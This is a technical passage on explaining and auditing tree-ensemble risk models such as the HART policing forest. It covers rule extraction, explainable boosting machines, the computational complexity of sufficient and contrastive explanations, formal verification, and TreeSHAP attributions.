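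The 16 cells of age and prior arrests from the three-tree example show how noise can do this. Suppose each cell holds the same number of people, and a rule forecasts either rearrest or no rearrest for each cell, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. If everyone in a cell has the same outcome, a rule that gets one cell wrong loses 6.25 percentage points of accuracy. If the rearrest rate is 60% in some cells and 40% in the others, the wrong forecast for a cell is still right for 40% of its members, so the rule loses only 1.25 points.

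| Rearrest rate in the two types of cell | Accuracy of the best rule | Points lost per wrong cell | Rules within 2.5 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 100% | 6.25 | 1 |
| 60% or 40% | 60% | 1.25 | 137 |
| 55% or 45% | 55% | 0.625 | 2,517 |

When more rules perform close to the best, one of them is more likely to fit on a card. Noise also makes a complicated rule harder to learn. If a flexible program has 25 records per cell and forecasts the more common outcome in each, with true rates of 60% and 40%, it will get about 15% of the cells wrong by chance and lose 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on average. A points score that pools records from many cells is much less affected by chance. Even if its simple form makes it get two cells wrong, it loses only 2.5 points, so it is more accurate than the flexible program. With 250 records per cell, the flexible program would make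 almost no such mistakes and would be the more accurate of the two.

The argument therefore depends on limited data as well as noise. It also depends on a simple rule that comes close to the true pattern, and there may not be one. Suppose the high-rate and low-rate cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard. A score that adds points for age and arrests can get at most 12 of the 16 cells right. If the rates are 55% and 45%, the best such score would be 52.5% accurate, against 55% for the best rule. Under a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points, the two would count as equally accurate, although the score has lost half of the best rule's advantage over tossing a coin. When outcomes are noisy, a small difference in accuracy can be a large share of a forecast's improvement over chance.

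Length of stay in the intensive-care records is very noisy, since even the ensemble explained only 32% of its variation. The lasso regression still explained about two-fifths less than the ensemble, so the noise did not make the linear formula good enough. A simple model of another form almost matched the ensemble, as the next part shows, so how much accuracy the added complexity buys depends on which kinds of simple model the builder is willing to try.

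Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, looked for near-equal models by removing one input at a time and refitting. He selected ten alternatives across heart disease and breast cancer records, and none lost more than 0.01 of AUC on held-out cases. In one pair of breast cancer models, a rule based on variation in tumour cells' radius picked out exactly the same patients as a rule based on variation in their area. But only three of the five heart disease alternatives, and none of the breast cancer ones, also closely matched the original model's forecasts for individual patients, so models with nearly the same overall accuracy can rank the same person differently.

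Builders can use this freedom to leave out inputs they would prefer not to use. Berk and colleagues estimated that removing race from the Philadelphia forest would increase its forecasting error by 2%. The forest would still have had the size of the Black population in each person's zip code area as an input.

### Extracting ten rules from 500 trees

Liu and colleagues' method begins with a full ensemble and keeps a few of its rules. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its nodes is a candidate rule, such as "ventilated in the first 24 hours and more than 16 diagnoses". Stopping at a node before the end of a branch gives a shorter rule. For each case that meets its conditions, a rule outputs the average outcome of the training cases at that node. The method then looks for the weights wⱼ that minimise

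½ Σ (outcome − Σ wⱼ × ruleⱼ)² + (1 / 2γ) Σ wⱼ²

while allowing at most K of the weights to differ from zero. All outcomes are measured from their average. The first term is the error on the training records, and the second discourages very large weights, with γ setting how strongly. A further condition prevents the program from choosing a rule together with a longer version of it from the same tree.

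The user repeats this for different values of K and stops when more rules no longer help much. In an example with wind-speed data, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and very little after that. The search is hard because a thousand trees with three levels of tests have about 10,000 nodes to choose from. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two leading commercial solvers failed to finish within three hours even on 100 small trees, while the team's own exact program took from seconds to about an hour. A faster approximate version handled 100,000 nodes in about five minutes. HART has about forty times as many nodes, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a forest that large.

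| Data | Simple model | Full ensemble | Ten extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income (R²) | 0.28 (one tree) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Intensive-care stay (R²) | 0.19 (lasso) | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The 500 income trees contain 32,000 rules, but the ten rules kept about four-fifths of the ensemble's gain over the single tree. On hospital stays, the ten rules kept about nine-tenths of the ensemble's gain over the lasso. Across 25 other data sets, cutting the ensemble to ten rules reduced R² by a median of about 10%. All these data sets have numerical outcomes, so the results may not carry over to a three-class forecast like HART's.

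The hospital rules form a scorecard. Each forecast starts from the average stay, and each rule that applies adds or subtracts some days. One rule adds 2.35 days for a ventilated patient who was not in the cardiac surgery unit and had no non-invasive ventilation. Another adds 1.65 days for a patient who breathes fast while on a ventilator and has no metastatic cancer. If only these two rules apply, the forecast is 4.00 days above the average.

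Short lists can still be awkward to read when their rules overlap. Four of the ten hospital rules test the number of diagnoses, with thresholds of 7.5, 8.5, 16.5 and 21.5. A ventilated patient with 22 diagnoses can trigger three of these rules, which together add 7.84 days, and no line of the card gives the effect of the number of diagnoses alone. Krishnamoorthy found worse cases in RuleFit, an older extraction method. On a data set about crabs, two of its rules covered almost the same animals, but one had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17.

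On the other hand, the card makes a possible mistake in the data easier to notice. Liu and colleagues describe the diagnosis codes as dating from admission, but hospitals usually assign the codes in this database after discharge, for billing. If the count came from those codes, patients may have had more diagnoses because they stayed longer, and the model would be using information that isn't available when it makes its prediction. A doctor could raise that question after reading the card's ten lines, but would find the problem much harder to spot in 1,000 trees.

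### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine limits the form of the model from the start. The program boosts small trees on each input in turn, with one input per tree, and merges each input's trees into one scale, as in the additive models of the previous section. It then looks for the pairs of inputs that would most reduce the remaining error and adds a grid for each pair. It includes groups of three or more inputs only if the user asks for them.

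Krishnamoorthy compared this type of model with others on twelve data sets, eleven of which had fewer than 600 records. He counted the conditions in each whole model and the conditions checked for one forecast to measure how much an auditor would have to read.

| Model | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model, mean (median) | Conditions per forecast, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 |
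| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 (4,844) | 342 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 |
| Source-disjoint ensemble | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 |

The explainable boosting machine had the highest average accuracy, ahead of both unrestricted ensembles. This fits the argument about noise and limited data, because a model that can't represent complicated interactions can't learn ones that appear only by chance. On the only large data set, 11,500 brain recordings, the boosted trees were slightly more accurate.

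The number of conditions overstates how hard the model is to read. Each step on a scale counts as a condition to check, so a smooth curve with 200 steps counts as 200 conditions, although a person can take in the curve at a glance. The count is more informative when the inputs have no familiar meaning. On the brain recordings, the model had 178 inputs and 145,155 conditions, and nobody is likely to study that many charts carefully.

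### Source-disjoint ensembles

Krishnamoorthy's own method, published in August 2026, is meant to produce a model with few conditions and little overlap. Its main restriction, which he calls source disjointness, is that each original input can belong to only one tree. In an ordinary boosted model, an input such as age may appear in 30 trees with 15 different cuts.

The program works in three stages. First it builds a list of candidate inputs, made up of the original ones, yes/no patterns that combine up to two of them, and sums such as the product or difference of two. Next it grows up to ten trees by boosting. Once a tree uses an input, no later tree can use it or anything calculated from it. The program keeps the tests in each tree but throws away the values in the leaves. Finally it fits a single logistic regression whose inputs are the leaves a case falls into, plus any candidates the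 trees left unused:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ (weight of the case's leaf in each tree) + Σ (weight × value of each unused candidate)

The regression includes a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The finished model is a logistic regression on features designed with the help of trees. It resembles Poretschkin's semi-automated scorecard, except that one tree can combine several inputs.

The smaller model averages 72 conditions, against 1,773 for XGBoost, and its average AUC is 0.008 lower. The loss is small but consistent, since XGBoost did better on eleven of the twelve data sets and tied on the other. Krishnamoorthy found no statistically significant difference between the smaller model and the random forest, but twelve data sets are too few to show that the two are equal. The averages also include a set of 88 surgical patients on which every model did worse than guessing and the forest did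 worst. Without that set, the forest's average lead over the smaller model grows from 0.007 to 0.017.

The separation between inputs is also less complete than the name suggests. By default it applies to the trees, while the unused candidates can still share inputs with one another. A stricter version that forbids this lost another 0.018 of AUC on average. Some expressions that count as a single condition would also be hard for a doctor to interpret. One heart disease rule subtracts an electrocardiogram measurement from the code number for the patient's type of chest pain, and another multiplies blood pressure by the code for a scan result. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that his counts do not measure mental effort and that user studies are still needed.

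He also did not test an ordinary logistic regression on the twelve data sets, so his results show how much of an ensemble's accuracy a smaller tree-based model can keep, but not whether the trees were needed.

### Describing a model or replacing it

A small model can either describe a large one or replace it. A surrogate model describes the large model by being fitted to its outputs, while the large model is still used to make the decisions. Breiman and Shang's born-again trees were surrogates, and so is LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. The extracted rules, explainable boosting machines and source-disjoint ensembles are fitted to the recorded outcomes instead, so they can make the forecasts in place of the large model.

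Surrogates and replacements need different tests. A surrogate needs high fidelity, meaning it must give the same outputs as the model it imitates, including its mistakes. If a surrogate matches HART on 90% of suspects, it gives the wrong forecast for HART on one suspect in ten. A replacement needs to predict accurately what people go on to do, and it may often disagree with the old model. Two yes/no models that are each right 70% of the time could agree on as few as 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues and Krishnamoorthy report accuracy but not fidelity, which is reasonable for replacements, but it means nobody should use their small models to explain what the original ensemble did.

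A surrogate can match all of a forest's forecasts on the available records and still use different inputs. Suppose a forest relies on postcode, and people from certain postcodes have more past arrests in the police file. A surrogate might reproduce all the forest's forecasts using arrests alone. An auditor reading the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the forest did not use postcode, and the error would become apparent only when someone from one of those postcodes had no arrests. An exact rewriting, such as the equivalent trees of Vidal and colleagues, avoids this problem but may be too large to read.

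A replacement also avoids the problem, because the forecast comes directly from the rules on the card. It may be less accurate, but a force can measure the loss on held-back records before switching. Durham had the 104,000 records needed to fit a points score or an explainable boosting machine, and it could have compared either one with HART on the 2013 cases.

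## Exact explanations of a single forecast and the cost of computing them

A police force that keeps using a random forest can still explain individual forecasts. A program can find which facts about a suspect were enough to produce a forecast, or which changes to those facts would have altered it. Both kinds of explanation can be exact, but computing them may take a long time.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

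A sufficient reason is a set of a case's input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs whose change would alter the prediction. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, define both formally. Let f be the model, x the case and S a set of inputs. S is a sufficient reason if

f(x's values on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible z

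and a contrastive explanation if

f(z on S, x's values elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one z

The combined votes of the invented trees A, B and C, shown in the earlier grid of ages and arrests, forecast rearrest for the 22-year-old with three arrests. His age alone is not a sufficient reason for this forecast, because the trees forecast no rearrest for a 22-year-old with no arrests. His arrests alone are not sufficient either, because the trees forecast no rearrest for a 40-year-old with three arrests. Only his age and arrests together guarantee the forecast.

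The pattern reverses for an 18-year-old with five arrests, whose forecast has two sufficient reasons. The vote is always "rearrest" for anyone under 19, so his age is one. It is also always "rearrest" for anyone with five or more arrests, so his number of arrests is the other. Changing only one input cannot alter his forecast, and the only contrastive explanation contains both age and number of arrests.

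Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could alter the forecast without changing any of the values that guarantee it. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) points out that programs can use this link to list both kinds of explanation.

A sufficient reason is minimal if every input in it is needed. One case can have minimal reasons of different lengths, and finding the shortest is harder than finding any minimal one. Ji and Darwiche also compute reasons that give ranges instead of single values. For the 22-year-old, the range version is "under 25 with three or more arrests", so he knows that turning 23 won't change the forecast.

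The definitions have a weakness, because "every possible z" includes people who can't exist. HART's builders set the years since the last serious offence to 100 for anyone who had none. Unless a rule prevents it, a program will also consider someone with serious offences and a 100 in that field. Even if only such impossible people get a different forecast, the program will rule them out by adding inputs to the reason. Contrastive explanations can also be useless as advice, since nobody can reduce his number of past arrests. They may still help a suspect notice that the police have recorded the number wrongly.

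### Why a list of paths is not enough

Officers could explain a forecast to a suspect by printing his path through each of HART's 509 trees. Anyone who meets all the conditions on those paths gets the same votes, so together the conditions guarantee the forecast. But the list of conditions is far longer than necessary, and it doesn't show which ones matter.

The 18-year-old's path tests age and arrests in tree A, only age in tree B and only arrests in tree C. These tests don't show that his age alone is enough for the forecast. If he had no arrests, tree A would switch to "no rearrest". Tree C's vote would stay the same because he is under 19, but his actual path never reached the branch that tests this. To find a sufficient reason, a program has to work out how the trees would vote on values the person doesn't have.

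It takes less computation to look for a majority explanation, the term *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses for a set of values that fixes the votes of more than half the trees, with each tree considered separately. A majority explanation is quick to check, but it can include facts that don't matter. Suppose one tree votes "high" for everyone with a job, another for everyone without one, and a third for everybody. The forest always forecasts high, so no facts about a suspect are needed to guarantee it. A majority explanation must still include whether he has a job, because otherwise only the third tree's vote is certain.

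### Quick questions and hard ones

Bassan and colleagues count a model as interpretable if a program can generate explanations of it efficiently. This usually means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The definition concerns how much work the computer has to do, not how much the reader does, so a single tree with 17,509 nodes counts as interpretable for most questions.

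To check a proposed sufficient reason in a single tree, a program finds every leaf that someone with the values it specifies could reach. The reason is sufficient if all those leaves give the same forecast. To find the smallest change that alters the forecast, the program searches the leaves with a different forecast for the one the person could reach by changing the fewest inputs. A tree the size of HART's has about 8,250 leaves, so a computer can do this in a moment.

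In a forest, the result depends on combinations of leaves, and the same questions fall into harder classes.

- NP contains the yes/no questions for which a "yes" has evidence that anyone can check quickly. "Could changing two inputs alter this forecast?" is one, because a person who has the altered case can simply run it through the forest.
- coNP contains the questions for which a "no" has such evidence. One counterexample is enough to show that a set of values is not a sufficient reason. Confirming that it is one may mean ruling out every combination of the other inputs, and 30 yes/no inputs have more than a billion.
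- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions such as "Is there a sufficient reason with at most five inputs?" Even someone who has a candidate must answer a coNP question to check it.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many versions of a case keep the same forecast.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. Bassan and colleagues combine earlier results with their own proofs in this comparison:

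| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear formula | Many linear formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the forecast? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
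| What share of the possible completions keep the forecast? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is an input's Shapley value? | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The Shapley values here divide up the final yes/no class; dividing up a total that adds the trees' outputs can be much faster.

The smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute for a formula than for a single tree. In a points score, a program can fix the inputs that could lose the most points, one after another, until even the worst values of the rest can't change the result. But counting is harder for a formula than for a tree, so the table doesn't rank models from simple to complex. That difficulty depends on the weights having many digits. With whole-number points, like those on Poretschkin's scorecards, a program can tabulate how many combinations produce each total.

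An explanation that is quick to compute may still be long, even for a simple formula. On the form with 21 yes/no questions and a threshold of 11, someone with 14 yeses is high risk. Any 11 of those yeses form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 364 such reasons. Switching any four yeses to noes changes the forecast, so there are 1,001 minimal contrastive explanations.

### Turning a logical formula into a forest

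To show why forests are hard to explain, Izza and Marques-Silva build forests that behave like logical formulas. They start with a formula that lists alternatives, such as "(under 21 and unemployed) or (over 40 and in debt) or (on bail and in debt)". For each alternative, they build a small tree that votes yes only if all its conditions hold. They then add trees that vote yes for everybody, one fewer than the number of alternatives.

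A formula with three alternatives gives five trees, one for each alternative and two that always vote yes. If at least one alternative holds, at least three trees vote yes, which is a majority. If none holds, only the two constant trees vote yes. The forest therefore gives the same answer as the formula for every person.

With no values fixed, the forest is guaranteed to predict yes exactly when the formula is true for every possible input. Checking whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem, so a fast way to check sufficient reasons in every forest would also solve that problem quickly.

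*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) first stated the result for the smallest sufficient reason, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof gave each part of a logical formula its own marker input and assumed that a reason would use only the markers. A reason could also use the formula's original inputs, so the two problems didn't match. Bassan and colleagues then proved the result in a different way.

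### Small trees, few trees and pairs of formulas

A forest of shallow trees can be as hard to explain as a forest of deep ones. The logical problem stays hard even when each alternative has only three conditions, and a tree needs only three tests to represent such an alternative.

Reducing the number of trees does help. A person lands in one leaf of each tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, and a program can check them all. Two trees with 40 leaves each have 1,600 combinations. Ten trees with 8 leaves each have the same 80 leaves in total, but more than a billion combinations. If the number of trees is fixed, every question in the table except the smallest sufficient reason can be answered in polynomial time. But the exponent is the number of trees, so this result doesn't help with a forest of 509 trees.

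Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones when explanations matter. But ensembles usually need many trees to be accurate.

Linear formulas differ because a vote between only two of them is already hard to explain. Suppose someone has a list of numbers and wants to know whether any selection of them adds up to exactly 1,000. One formula can vote yes if the selection's total is below 1,000, and another can vote yes if it is above. If a tie counts as a yes, the result is no only when the total is exactly 1,000. Checking whether the result is yes for every selection therefore means solving the original problem, which is hard when the numbers have many digits.

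The difficulty here comes from turning each formula's output into a vote. Averaging the log-odds of two logistic regressions instead gives another logistic regression, which is as easy to explain as the originals. The difficulty is therefore not specific to trees. Combining neural networks causes no similar jump in difficulty, because a single network is already hard to explain and a program can quickly merge several into one.

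These are all worst-case results. If the usual beliefs about NP are right, no program can explain every forest quickly, but that doesn't show that a forest trained on police records is among the hard ones. Nearly half the trees in Izza and Marques-Silva's construction give the same answer for every person, which would be strange in a trained model. The forest of 21 one-test trees is also an ensemble, and anyone can explain its forecasts by counting yeses.

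### How a solver explains a forest

A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds a combination of true and false values that satisfies them all or proves that none exists. To use one, Izza and Marques-Silva translate the forest into logical conditions. They divide each numerical input, such as age, into ranges at every threshold in the trees. They turn each path through a tree into a rule, such as "if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, tree 1 votes yes". A final condition requires the votes to add up to a different forecast from the one the forest made.

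In one example, three trees forecast heart disease from four inputs. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no.

A program starts with all four values fixed and frees them one at a time. After it frees weight and then circulation, the solver still can't find a patient with the opposite forecast, so neither value is needed to guarantee the forecast. When the program also frees blocked arteries, the solver finds a patient without them whom the forest would classify as healthy, so the program fixes that value again. The same happens with chest pain. Blocked arteries and chest pain are therefore a minimal sufficient reason for the forecast, although the patient's paths through the trees test all four inputs. HART has 34 inputs, so this method would take 34 searches per suspect.

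Izza and Marques-Silva tried their exact program on forests for 32 data sets, each with 100 trees between three and eight tests deep. Although the problem is hard in theory, the average time per case on a laptop was under a second for all but three data sets. For one forest with 64 inputs and ten classes, the average was 2.8 seconds, and the slowest case took 14.6 seconds. The program was also faster in 96% of cases than Anchor, a popular approximate method that looks for a rule that usually holds, with no guarantee.

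### What the 2026 programs can handle

Takemura and colleagues used answer set programming, in which the user writes logical rules that define a valid solution and a solver searches for one or all such solutions. They compared it with PyXAI, a SAT-based program, on 20 data sets. The forests had 100 trees, each at most six tests deep, and each program had 100 seconds per case.

| Task for a random forest | PyXAI finished | Answer set programming finished |
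|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | 100% | 57.7% |
| One contrastive explanation | 60.8% | 100% |
| All contrastive explanations | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One majority explanation | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majority explanations | 0.4% | 6.4% |

For single trees, both programs finished every task. For forests, at least one program could find a single explanation of each kind, but usually neither could list them all. The rules that Takemura and colleagues print for contrastive explanations also seem to treat each test as independent of the others, so a program following them could change an 18-year-old's forecast by making him both over 25 and under 21.

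On the COMPAS reoffending records, PyXAI found an average of 3.9 contrastive explanations per case, averaging 1.5 tests each, while answer set programming found an average of 22,086 majority explanations, averaging about 14 tests each. These averages cover only the cases that each program finished. A defendant could use four short explanations, but nobody could read 22,086, and an official who picked one of them would be choosing which facts to mention.

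Ji and Darwiche's program does most of the computation in advance by converting a whole forest into the decision graphs described earlier. They tested 19 forests with up to 100 trees, each at most four tests deep. The conversion took between half a second and 53 minutes per class. Listing every sufficient reason for a case then took less than 0.04 seconds on average for 13 of the forests. It took 77 seconds for the radar forest, because each decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average.

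In all 19 forests, changing fewer than two inputs on average was enough to alter a decision. The new values can be as extreme as the data allow, so this does not necessarily mean that the forecasts are fragile. The forecast from a points score with one heavily weighted input would also change easily, and Ji and Darwiche did not test any formulas for comparison.

HART is much larger than any of these models. A forest of 100 trees, each eight tests deep, has at most 51,100 nodes, while HART had about 4.2 million decision points. A solver might still be able to explain one of its forecasts exactly, since solving time depends on a forest's structure as well as its size, but nobody seems to have tried.

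### Checking a property of the whole model

Solvers can also check a rule that should hold for everyone. An auditor might want proof that an extra arrest never lowers a forecast. In a logistic regression with one weight for arrests, the sign of that weight shows whether the rule holds. For an ensemble, *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) describes a program that searches for two cases that together break the rule. If no such pair exists, the rule holds for every possible input. When a search takes too long, the program splits the range of inputs in two and searches each part. It confirmed such a rule for boosted models with at most 50 trees, trained on artificial data.

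When a forecast is a sum of trees, checking each tree separately is sometimes a faster way to prove something about the whole model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines a model that forecasts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and tests whether stronger shaking could ever lower the forecast. Checking all 100 trees together took 480 seconds, while checking them separately took under a second each. If every tree passes, the whole model does too, because a sum can't fall if none of its parts falls. But a failed check on one tree doesn't prove that the whole model fails, because the other trees may more than make up for the fall in that tree's output.

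The shortcut also fails for a three-way vote like HART's. In case 6 of Urwin's study, 248 trees voted high, 242 moderate and 19 low. Suppose one more arrest on record moved seven of the 19 from low to moderate and changed no other votes. Every tree's forecast would stay the same or rise, but moderate would win by 249 votes to 248, so the man's overall forecast would drop from high to moderate. A single score with two cut-offs can't behave like this if more arrests always add points. An auditor of HART would have to check the combined vote.

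*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes checks of whether a model's output always stays within a plausible range. In one example, they worked for random forests but not for boosted trees. A fast method that only estimates the limits of the output settled the question for the forests in a fraction of a second, but its limits for the boosted models were too wide to prove anything. The exact method rules out combinations of paths that no single case could follow, such as "under 21" in one tree and "over 25" in another. The trees here shared few inputs, so too many combinations remained.

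*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents a program that can be stopped at any time and still give upper and lower bounds on a model's highest possible score. These bounds may be useful even if the program can't finish. For instance, it might show that nobody's risk score can exceed 2.1 and find a case that scores 1.8. The model then passes if the auditor's limit is 2.5 and fails if it is 1.5. Only a limit between 1.8 and 2.1 would require more computing.

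For some properties, an auditor needs a count as well as a yes-or-no answer. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible inputs into regions and counts those where a small change in chosen inputs can alter the class. In the grid of 16 cells for trees A, B and C, moving a person to the next age band changes the forecast in 6 cells. An auditor could use such a count to see how often a sensitive input can decide the outcome. But the count gives every region equal weight, so the auditor would also need to know how many real people, if any, fall in each.

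## Dividing a forecast among its inputs with Shapley values

A sufficient reason lists the inputs that guarantee a forecast, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Lenders and police forces often want a figure for every input, such as "arrests added 12 points to this person's risk and age added 8". The best-known way to calculate these figures is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular program, applies it to forecasts.

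### Sixty points for fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) explains the idea with a small tree that scores the risk of a disease. A patient with both a fever and a cough scores 80, and everyone else scores 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms is therefore 60 points above average, and the task is to divide those points between the fever and the cough.

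An older method follows the patient's path through the tree. The tree tests fever first. Learning that the patient has a fever raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If the tree had tested cough first, cough would get 20 points and fever 40, even though every patient's score would be the same.

The method can also lower an input's credit when the input's effect on the forecast grows. Lundberg and colleagues change a tree so that it adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and the new tree tests cough first. Cough now matters more, but its credit falls from 40 points to 25.

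The Shapley value averages over every order in which the inputs could become known. In the first tree, fever and cough get 30 points each. In the second, cough gets 35 and fever 30. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output from also learning i.

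The inputs' Shapley values always add up to the forecast minus the average forecast. Lundberg and colleagues cite a proof that Shapley values are the only way to divide a forecast into such a sum that also gives missing inputs a share of zero and never lowers an input's share when the model changes to give that input a larger effect.

### How TreeSHAP works

With HART's 34 inputs, the formula involves about 17 billion sets of inputs. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, gets the same result for a tree without listing them.

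To compute v(S), the program follows the person's own branch at each test of an input in S. At any other test, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training records that went that way.

Tree A from the first section forecasts rearrest for people under 25 with two or more prior arrests. Suppose 40% of the training records have two or more arrests, and 30% of those belong to people under 25. The expected outputs for the 22-year-old with three arrests are as follows.

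| Inputs known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Arrests only | 0.30 |
| Age only | 0.40 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning his arrests adds 0.18 to the forecast if they come first and 0.60 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.39. Age adds 0.28 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its share is 0.49. The two shares add up to 0.88, the difference between his forecast and the average output.

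TreeSHAP goes down each path once. For every leaf, it keeps one total for each number of known inputs, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on that number. Here the totals for the "rearrest" leaf are 0.12 with no inputs known, 0.70 with one known (0.30 + 0.40) and 1 with both known.

To find the share due to arrests, the program removes the arrests test from these totals. That leaves 0.3 if age is unknown and 1 if it is known, which average 0.65. Knowing his arrests raises the chance of passing the removed test from 0.4, the fraction of records that pass it, to 1. The program multiplies the average by this difference of 0.6, so the share is 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. It repeats this for each input on the path and multiplies each share by the leaf's value. Inputs that the path never tests have no effect on that leaf. If a path tests the same input twice, the program merges the two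 tests.

A path with 13 different inputs has 8,192 possible sets of known inputs, but those sets have only 14 possible sizes. Grouping the sets by size reduces the running time from order TL2ᴹ to order TLD², for T trees with at most L leaves each, M inputs and a maximum depth of D. For a forest with HART's dimensions and balanced trees, this cuts the number of steps from about 70 million billion to about 700 million. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a boosted model with 1,000 trees, each ten tests deep, in 0.08 seconds.

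### Correlated inputs

The result also depends on how unknown inputs are treated. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several treatments. The conditional treatment averages the model's output over people who share the known values. The interventional treatment keeps the known values and fills in the rest from the whole population, ignoring any link between the two. The baseline treatment fills in the missing values from one reference case. The first two treatments agree if the inputs are independent, but inputs from police records rarely are.

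Suppose a tree forecasts rearrest (1) for anyone with three or more arrests and no rearrest (0) for everyone else, and never tests postcode. Half of all suspects live in one area, where 80% have three or more arrests, compared with 20% elsewhere. A suspect from that area with three arrests gets a forecast of 1, while the average forecast is 0.5.

| Treatment of missing inputs | Share of arrests | Share of postcode |
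|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0 |

Postcode gets credit under the conditional treatment because it helps to predict the number of arrests. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, objects that this breaks the principle of giving zero credit to inputs that don't contribute to a forecast. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcode should choose the interventional treatment. But this treatment combines values from different people, so it may rely on the model's output for people who can't exist, such as someone with serious offences on record and HART's code for having none.

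The 2018 version of TreeSHAP estimates the conditional treatment from the counts in the tree, so its results can depend on how the tree is written. For the tree above, it gives postcode a share of zero because no path tests postcode. A second tree could test postcode first and then test for three or more arrests on both sides. It would give everyone the same forecast, but TreeSHAP would give postcode a share of 0.15. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes a later version that avoids this because the interventional treatment uses only the model's outputs.

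The choice between conditional and interventional values also affects how hard they are to compute. Marzouk and colleagues report that exact conditional values are NP-hard to compute even for a single tree or a linear regression when the population is an actual data set. Interventional values take polynomial time for both models.

### A quick sum and a hard vote

TreeSHAP's speed is consistent with the complexity table in the previous section. The table lists Shapley values as #P-hard for many trees when they explain the final class, whereas TreeSHAP divides the sum of the trees' outputs among the inputs.

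If a model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, its average output is the sum of the trees' averages, whichever inputs are known. An input's share in the whole model is therefore the sum of its shares in the separate trees, so a program can explain 509 trees one at a time and add the results. Marzouk and colleagues prove that this kind of total stays tractable under the interventional and baseline treatments. The shares no longer add across trees when the model predicts a class, because it then has to compare the total with a threshold or with the votes for another class.

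The quick shares can misrepresent how each answer affected the class. Suppose a yes to one question is worth three points, a yes to either of two others is worth one point, and high risk starts at three points. Half the population answers yes to each question, independently of the others. Someone with three yeses has 5 points, against an average of 2.5, so the shares are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. But the class depends only on the first answer, because a yes to that question is enough for high risk and the other two add up to at most two points. When the class is divided instead of the points, the first answer gets the whole 0.5 and the others get nothing.

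In case 6 of Urwin's study, "high" beat "moderate" by six votes. TreeSHAP could quickly divide that margin among the man's 34 inputs, because each vote total is a sum over the trees, and so is the difference between two totals. It is hard to work out how much each input contributed to "high" winning, as opposed to the size of the margin.

### Equal shares and different what-if answers

For a linear formula, an input's interventional share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. The invented logistic regression in the first section gave the 22-year-old log-odds of −0.06. If the average suspect is 35 and has one prior arrest, the average log-odds are −1.25. His arrests add 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 and his age adds 0.03 × 13 = 0.39, for a total of −0.06. He can also tell from each share how much lower his log-odds would have been if that input had been average.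 With one prior arrest instead of three, they would have been exactly 0.80 lower.

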